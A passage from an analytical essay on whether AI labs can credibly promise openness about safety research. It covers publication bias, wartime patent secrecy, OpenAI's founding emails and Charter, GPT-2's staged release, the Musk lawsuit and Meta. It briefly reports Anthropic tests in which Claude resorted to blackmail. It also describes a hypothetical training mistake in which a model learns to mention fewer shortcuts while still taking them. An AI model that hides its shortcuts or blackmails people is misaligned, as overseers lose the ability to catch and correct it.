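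Zero-knowledge proofs would help only a little. Google could prove its claim because a computer can count the operations in a circuit and test whether it gives the right answers. Nobody knows how to turn "this model won't deceive its users" into a calculation like that. A lab might be able to prove that a particular model got a certain score on a fixed test, but readers would still have to judge whether the test measured deception.

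Even a perfect proof would leave other researchers without the method. Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, points out that nobody else can use knowledge that stays hidden. Researchers hide a cryptographic attack to prevent its use, but hiding a safety technique leaves other labs' models less safe than they could be.

### The lab chooses which findings appear

The most serious problem with selective disclosure is that a lab can publish its good findings more often than its bad ones. A lab with 100 safety findings, 30 of them bad, might publish 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Readers would then see 63 good findings and nine bad ones, so only 12.5% of the published findings would be bad, compared with 30% of all the findings.

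This lab would look very open because it has published 72 of its 100 findings. A lab that published a random 20 would give a truer picture of how often things go wrong, since about six of the 20 would be bad. But readers would learn about fewer problems, so the more open lab might be more useful to someone trying to fix them.

Readers can't correct for the bias because they don't know how strong it is. If the lab publishes good and bad findings at the same rate, a published share of 12.5% bad findings means that 12.5% of all its findings are bad. If it publishes 90% of the good ones but only 10% of the bad ones, the same published share means that about 56% of all its findings are bad. Publishing more papers under the same policy wouldn't help readers tell these cases apart.

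The bias can arise without any intent to mislead. Staff may spend longer checking an alarming result than a reassuring one, or a manager may ask for one more experiment and then move the team to the next model. But DeepMind's reported decision to block a paper on ChatGPT's vulnerabilities suggests that labs sometimes withhold safety findings for reasons unrelated to their quality.

Labs publish some embarrassing findings, such as Anthropic's tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail. Admitting a mistake in training could hurt a lab more. For example, a lab might mean to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally apply the penalty to its written reasoning. The model would then learn to mention fewer shortcuts while still taking them. The training would appear to have worked, but the shortcuts would be harder for people to catch.

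If the lab published this, other labs could avoid the same mistake. Outsiders could also test the general claim by penalizing the written reasoning of an open-weight model, so the finding would be useful even without the full training details.

But a disclosure like this wouldn't show that the lab publishes bad findings as often as good ones, because it can't show how many others were never published. The lab with 100 findings, which hides 21 of its 30 bad ones, would still publish nine. A mistake that a company already understands is also much easier to publish than one it can't fix.

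A lab could deal with much of this by publishing a list of its planned safety tests before running them. Suppose the 100 findings came from 100 listed tests. Readers would see nine bad results, 63 good ones and 28 tests with no published result. They could work out that between 9% and 37% of the results were bad, and they could ask about the missing ones. The lab could still leave off tests it expected to go badly, but it would have to guess the results in advance.

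### What wartime secrecy cost later inventors

Secrecy can also slow research that would have built on the hidden work. Daniel Gross studied this in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), using American patent applications from the Second World War. The government issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. Inventors under an order could not disclose their inventions or apply for patents abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended.

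Gross compared fields that received many secrecy orders with fields that received few. Firms shifted their patenting away from the heavily restricted fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the war. Secrecy also reduced the commercial use of the inventions and the number of later inventions that built on them. But it seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

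The comparison with AI labs is imperfect. The wartime government forced secrecy on inventors who often wanted to sell their inventions, which gave firms a reason to work on something else. A frontier lab chooses its own secrets and profits from them, so secrecy is unlikely to drive it out of capability research. AI researchers can also take their knowledge to a competitor more easily than wartime inventors could, so secrets may leak faster from a modern lab.

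The finding about later inventions probably applies better, because researchers can't build on work they have never seen, whoever is hiding it. Someone who fears a race may welcome the resulting delay in capability research, but a delay in safety research is purely a loss unless the hidden work was itself dangerous. Gross's results therefore fit the labs' compromise fairly well in principle. They also suggest that withholding safety findings for only a few years could hold back other people's work for much longer.

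## Whether promises of staged openness can be believed

A lab can stop publishing its safety research at any time, so the compromise of sharing safety findings while withholding capability research depends on promises to keep sharing. OpenAI has the best-documented record of such promises, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made many of its founders' emails public. The founders expected almost from the start to share less as AI improved. They told the public only gradually, and no outsider could decide when OpenAI should start sharing less.

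### Three different promises

People use "staged openness" for at least three promises. A lab can promise to share now and share less later, as OpenAI did in its 2018 Charter. It can promise to release one model in steps, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. Or it can promise to keep sharing safety research even if it becomes secretive about everything else.

Anyone can check a promise to release a model in steps, because the full model either appears or doesn't. A promise to share less later is almost impossible to break, because both publishing and not publishing are consistent with it. A promise to keep sharing safety research matters most for outside scrutiny, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab is keeping it, because they don't know what the lab has found.

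### Why a lab gains by closing later

A new lab has good reasons to publish because it has few secrets worth stealing and needs to hire people who could work anywhere. A few years later, it may have one of the best models in the world, methods that are valuable to rivals, and staff whose unvested stock makes leaving expensive. The lab now gains less from publishing and gives away more, so secrecy becomes attractive even if the founders meant their promises of openness. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

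Researchers who expect this will give up less pay for the promise. Suppose publishing is worth $90,000 a year to a researcher, close to the gap that Stern's main estimate implies for a $300,000 job, and a lab promises to let her publish for four years. If she is certain the lab will keep its promise, the promise is worth $360,000 to her, and she would accept a salary up to $90,000 a year lower than a closed lab's.

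Now suppose the lab has a 30% chance of closing each year, starting with the first, and never reopens. The chance that she can still publish is 70% in the first year, 49% in the second, 34% in the third and 24% in the fourth. On average, she gets about 1.8 years of publishing, worth about $160,000. She would therefore accept a pay cut of at most about $40,000 a year over the four years.

| Chance of closing each year | Expected years of publishing | Value of the promise | Largest acceptable pay cut per year |
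|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | $360,000 | $90,000 |
| 10% | 3.1 | $279,000 | $70,000 |
| 30% | 1.8 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| 50% | 0.9 | $84,000 | $21,000 |

These numbers are invented and apply only if she stays all four years at the salary she first accepted. If she could move to another open lab the day hers stopped being open, she would risk much less by believing the promise.

Researchers' doubts hurt a lab that really intends to stay open. In the 30% case, it has to pay her $50,000 a year more than if she trusted it completely. It could fix this with a contract that raises her salary by $90,000 if it ever stops her from publishing, so that she could accept the full $90,000 pay cut without risk. But this would save only $2 million a year for 40 such researchers, which is very little to a company that spends billions on computing power. Frontier labs therefore have little financial reason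 to make their promises believable to staff.

### What OpenAI's founders said in public and in private

When it launched on December 11, 2015, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. It didn't mention that it might become less open. Fortune (2015) contrasted the new nonprofit with research groups that often share their papers but ultimately serve commercial interests.

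The founders wanted the announcement to help them recruit. Three days before it, Musk told Sam Altman in an email that its whole point was to attract top talent. OpenAI couldn't match its rivals' pay. In February 2016 it was offering new hires a salary of $175,000 and an annual bonus of $125,000, while one candidate was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook. Greg Brockman, another cofounder, wrote that this candidate was close to accepting but worried about the pay cut. We can't use the pay gap to measure how much researchers valued being able to publish, since the mission and the prospective colleagues also attracted people.

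Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make things more dangerous. Musk forwarded the warning to his cofounders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on January 2, 2016, agreeing that if AI improved very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science." Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces the exchange from the court record.

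He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes," and Musk answered, "Yup."

Sutskever is describing the incentive problem shortly before he faced it himself. But his reason for closing later was safety, and nothing in the email suggests he thought this was a pretext. He seems to have believed both that openness would help OpenAI hire people and that it would eventually become dangerous.

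The email was private until March 2024, when OpenAI released it to answer Musk's accusations. In the main text of its post, OpenAI (2024) quoted the lines about becoming less open but stopped just before the words about recruitment, although it included the full email further down.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but it didn't say which concerns would count or how capable a model would have to be. It was more precise when it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." It could have attached a similar condition to the clause on publishing.

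### GPT-2 came out in steps

OpenAI first used the clause ten months later. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and released only a version about 8% of that size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that people might use the full model to produce fake news, spam or abuse. OpenAI quoted the Charter's sentence on reduced publishing and wrote that it wasn't sure it had made the right decision. It promised to discuss the matter publicly again in six months.

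OpenAI didn't promise to release the full model. MIT Technology Review reports that the company moved to a "staged release" in May, when it published a somewhat larger version. It published a version about half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November.

OpenAI kept its word on GPT-2. It published its six-month update on time, and said there that a worrying finding by one of its research partners, or malicious use of the version already out, could still change its plan to release everything. It had given four outside research groups early access to the full model, so the delay gave them time to study, for example, how extremists might use it and how well software could detect its writing.

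But this promise was easy to keep. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so holding it back longer would have achieved little. The model was also worth very little compared with the ones OpenAI sells now. Its release is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab would keep a promise to release a model worth billions of dollars. Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, has since called the original concern misplaced.

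Developers don't always control the steps of a staged release. Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion on a website before releasing the weights, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after the website opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### A disclosed plan, or a promise nobody could read correctly?

OpenAI can make a decent case that it changed as planned. Before the launch, Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In March 2016, Brockman wrote in a draft reply to a Wired fact checker that giving research away was best for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. The Charter made this expectation official, so anyone who joined after reading it had fair warning.

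Early employees also got much of what OpenAI had offered them. It was still publishing detailed papers in 2020, such as the one on GPT-3. A researcher who joined in early 2016 because they wanted to publish could have done so for at least four years.

The case against OpenAI is that outsiders had no way to know what would lead it to publish less. Its Charter mentioned safety and security as reasons, but its GPT-4 report also cited competition. OpenAI had accepted commercial limits on openness years before that report. In July 2019, while it was still releasing GPT-2 in stages, it gave Microsoft an exclusive one-year license to commercialize one of its models and agreed not to open-source that model during the year, according to a January 2026 court order reproduced in FindLaw's *Elon MUSK, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel ALTMAN, et al., Defendants*.

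Sutskever's later remarks also fit badly with a plan to close when AI became dangerous. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that it would be irresponsible to open-source very powerful models in the future, but that current models weren't that capable. OpenAI had already closed by then. A month earlier, when a reporter asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, he had replied, "Flat out, we were wrong," which sounds more like a change of mind than a plan carried out from 2016.

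In March 2018, after hearing about OpenAI's commercial plans, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew that their "open effort" to gather talent might become the basis for a closed business. Scott's later testimony weakens the email as evidence that he saw a conflict between the two. GeekWire reports that he testified in 2026 that he had only been asking whether OpenAI was in a position to pursue the plans it was pitching. He also said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, who turned out to be investing in the new business.

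The fairest reading is that OpenAI disclosed in 2018 that it would publish less, but gave an incomplete reason. Someone who joined that year and read the Charter could expect fewer papers, but would also have expected danger to be the reason, and sharing safety research to become more important as OpenAI published less. Calvin French-Owen's 2025 report that most of OpenAI's safety work went unpublished is hard to reconcile with that expectation about safety research, though without a count from 2018 we can't say whether the published share has fallen.

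### Musk's lawsuit didn't settle the question

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He sued in August 2024, claiming he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and remain open source. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations were unconditional. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the evidence about the two conditions was disputed enough to need a trial. She had earlier called it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

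In May, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the jurors answered questions only about the time limit and that Musk said he would appeal. Because the jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026), the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI ever made a binding promise to be open, or whether it broke one.

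The way Musk lost is a warning to anyone who relies on such a promise. He argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he couldn't have discovered the alleged fraud until 2023. A lab might first withhold a model's weights, then its training data, then its size, without clearly breaking its word on any single day. By the time the change is obvious, the deadline for suing may have passed.

A researcher would probably have an even harder time in court. The judge let Musk sue because he was a donor who claimed to have set conditions on his gifts. An employee who took a pay cut because OpenAI said it would "strongly encourage" publishing would have to show that the statement amounted to a contract.

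### Meta promised open models

Meta's promise was about models more than research. In an open letter in July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He argued that people could believe him because Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away wouldn't hurt its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. The following spring, Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed.

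Zuckerberg's commercial argument was a good reason to believe the promise in 2024, but people should expect a company that is open for business reasons to close when its business changes. A commercial argument is still more useful to outsiders than a statement of values, because they can observe whether the business is changing.

Meta's early openness also has a lasting benefit, because people who downloaded its Llama models can keep running and studying them whatever Meta does next. OpenAI can't take back GPT-2 either. A promise to keep publishing, by contrast, gives outsiders nothing until the next paper appears. But researchers will learn less and less about the newest systems from these released models.

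### How companies have kept other promises

Few studies have checked whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 got zero for securing their model weights.

The scores are based on what companies had disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but never describes how would also get zero. The study is therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can verify the commitments than of whether companies honor them. It also covers a broad set of safety pledges and doesn't measure whether a lab publishes the research it said it would.

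In an account of its own voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its board's Safety and Security Committee, formed in May 2024, could delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. Outsiders can confirm that the committee exists but can't easily find out how often it has delayed a release.

Some commitments are also conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted Gary Marcus, a longtime OpenAI critic, as saying the company was signaling that nothing it says about safety is "carved in stone." That is a bit unfair, because a company that says in advance when it may change its requirements is more honest than one that changes them without warning. But the clause does make OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on those of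 its least careful competitor.

When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that companies have another reason to cut corners because credible commitments to safety are hard to make and verify, according to Fortune (2024). A lab that can't prove it is being careful gets little credit for it, and it can't be sure that its rivals are being careful either.

### What would make a promise believable

A lab could start by stating what would trigger it to share less, such as "We will stop publishing training methods once a model can do most of our research engineers' work." Outsiders could then at least ask whether that has happened. They learn almost nothing from "We will share less as capabilities rise," because capabilities always rise.

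Somebody other than the lab should judge whether it has kept its promise of staged openness. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a similar role for a neutral "staged release board", which would decide who gets early access to new models. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing their access if they published unflattering results. A board like this could also decide whether a lab has good reason to withhold a safety finding.

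The lab should also face a penalty beyond bad publicity for breaking the promise, such as a fine or an automatic pay rise for the researchers it silences. Some rights should survive even if the lab's leaders change their minds or are replaced. A contract or a law can protect such rights, and people who have already downloaded a model can keep using it.

The promises discussed here do poorly on most of these tests:

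| Promise | Trigger | Outside judge | Cost of breaking it | What survives a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founding statement | None | None | Reputation | Papers and code already out |
| Charter: publish less later | "Safety and security concerns" | None | Hard to break | Papers and code already out |
| Charter: share safety research | None | None | Reputation | Findings already out |
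| GPT-2's release in steps | Misuse or a worrying finding | None, but partners supplied evidence | Reputation | The released models |
| Meta's open models | None | None | Reputation | The released models |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR | Redaction categories set in advance | METR can comment on redactions | Public criticism by METR | Reports already out |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors | Broad confidentiality terms | Transluce can report refusals | Public criticism | Reports already out |

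The 2026 evaluator agreements are more credible than the earlier promises because someone outside the lab can see when it withholds something. METR can object publicly to Anthropic's redactions, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could object when it decided not to publish a paper in 2023. But METR can't overrule Anthropic, which could decline to renew METR's access. OpenAI's first assessments last only weeks or months, so it can change the terms once those assessments end.

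Under OpenAI's restructuring, the Safety and Security Committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt a model's release, according to Claims Journal (2026). The committee isn't an outside body, though, because the foundation is part of OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, writes that the committee "supposedly" has this power. Stopping an unsafe model is also different from making the company publish what it knows about one.

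In April 2026, OpenAI promised in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) to be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change. If it keeps this promise, researchers should at least hear about the next retreat from openness. But the essay doesn't mention publishing research, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI still stands by what it wrote about safety research in 2018.

Laws pass more of the tests than any of the labs' promises do. If a large developer doesn't publish the risk summaries that California's SB 53 requires, the state attorney general can seek fines, and a new chief executive can't cancel the requirement. In its policy agenda, OpenAI supports SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar bill in Illinois. A lab's support for a law that binds it is better evidence of its intentions than another voluntary pledge, though the lab may also prefer these laws to stricter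 ones. None of the three would require a lab to publish a paper on how to detect deception.

A promise of openness can also be too strict. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been legally required to publish everything they found, they would have had to reveal this December's cryptographic weaknesses before anyone could fix them. So a promise to share safety research needs exceptions, and the lab shouldn't decide alone when they apply. For example, a lab could commit in its employment contracts to let staff publish any safety finding after six months unless an outside panel agrees that the details would help someone cause serious harm. The panel would publish the number of findings it held back each year. Researchers considering a job there could then rely on the contract rather than on the founders' good intentions.
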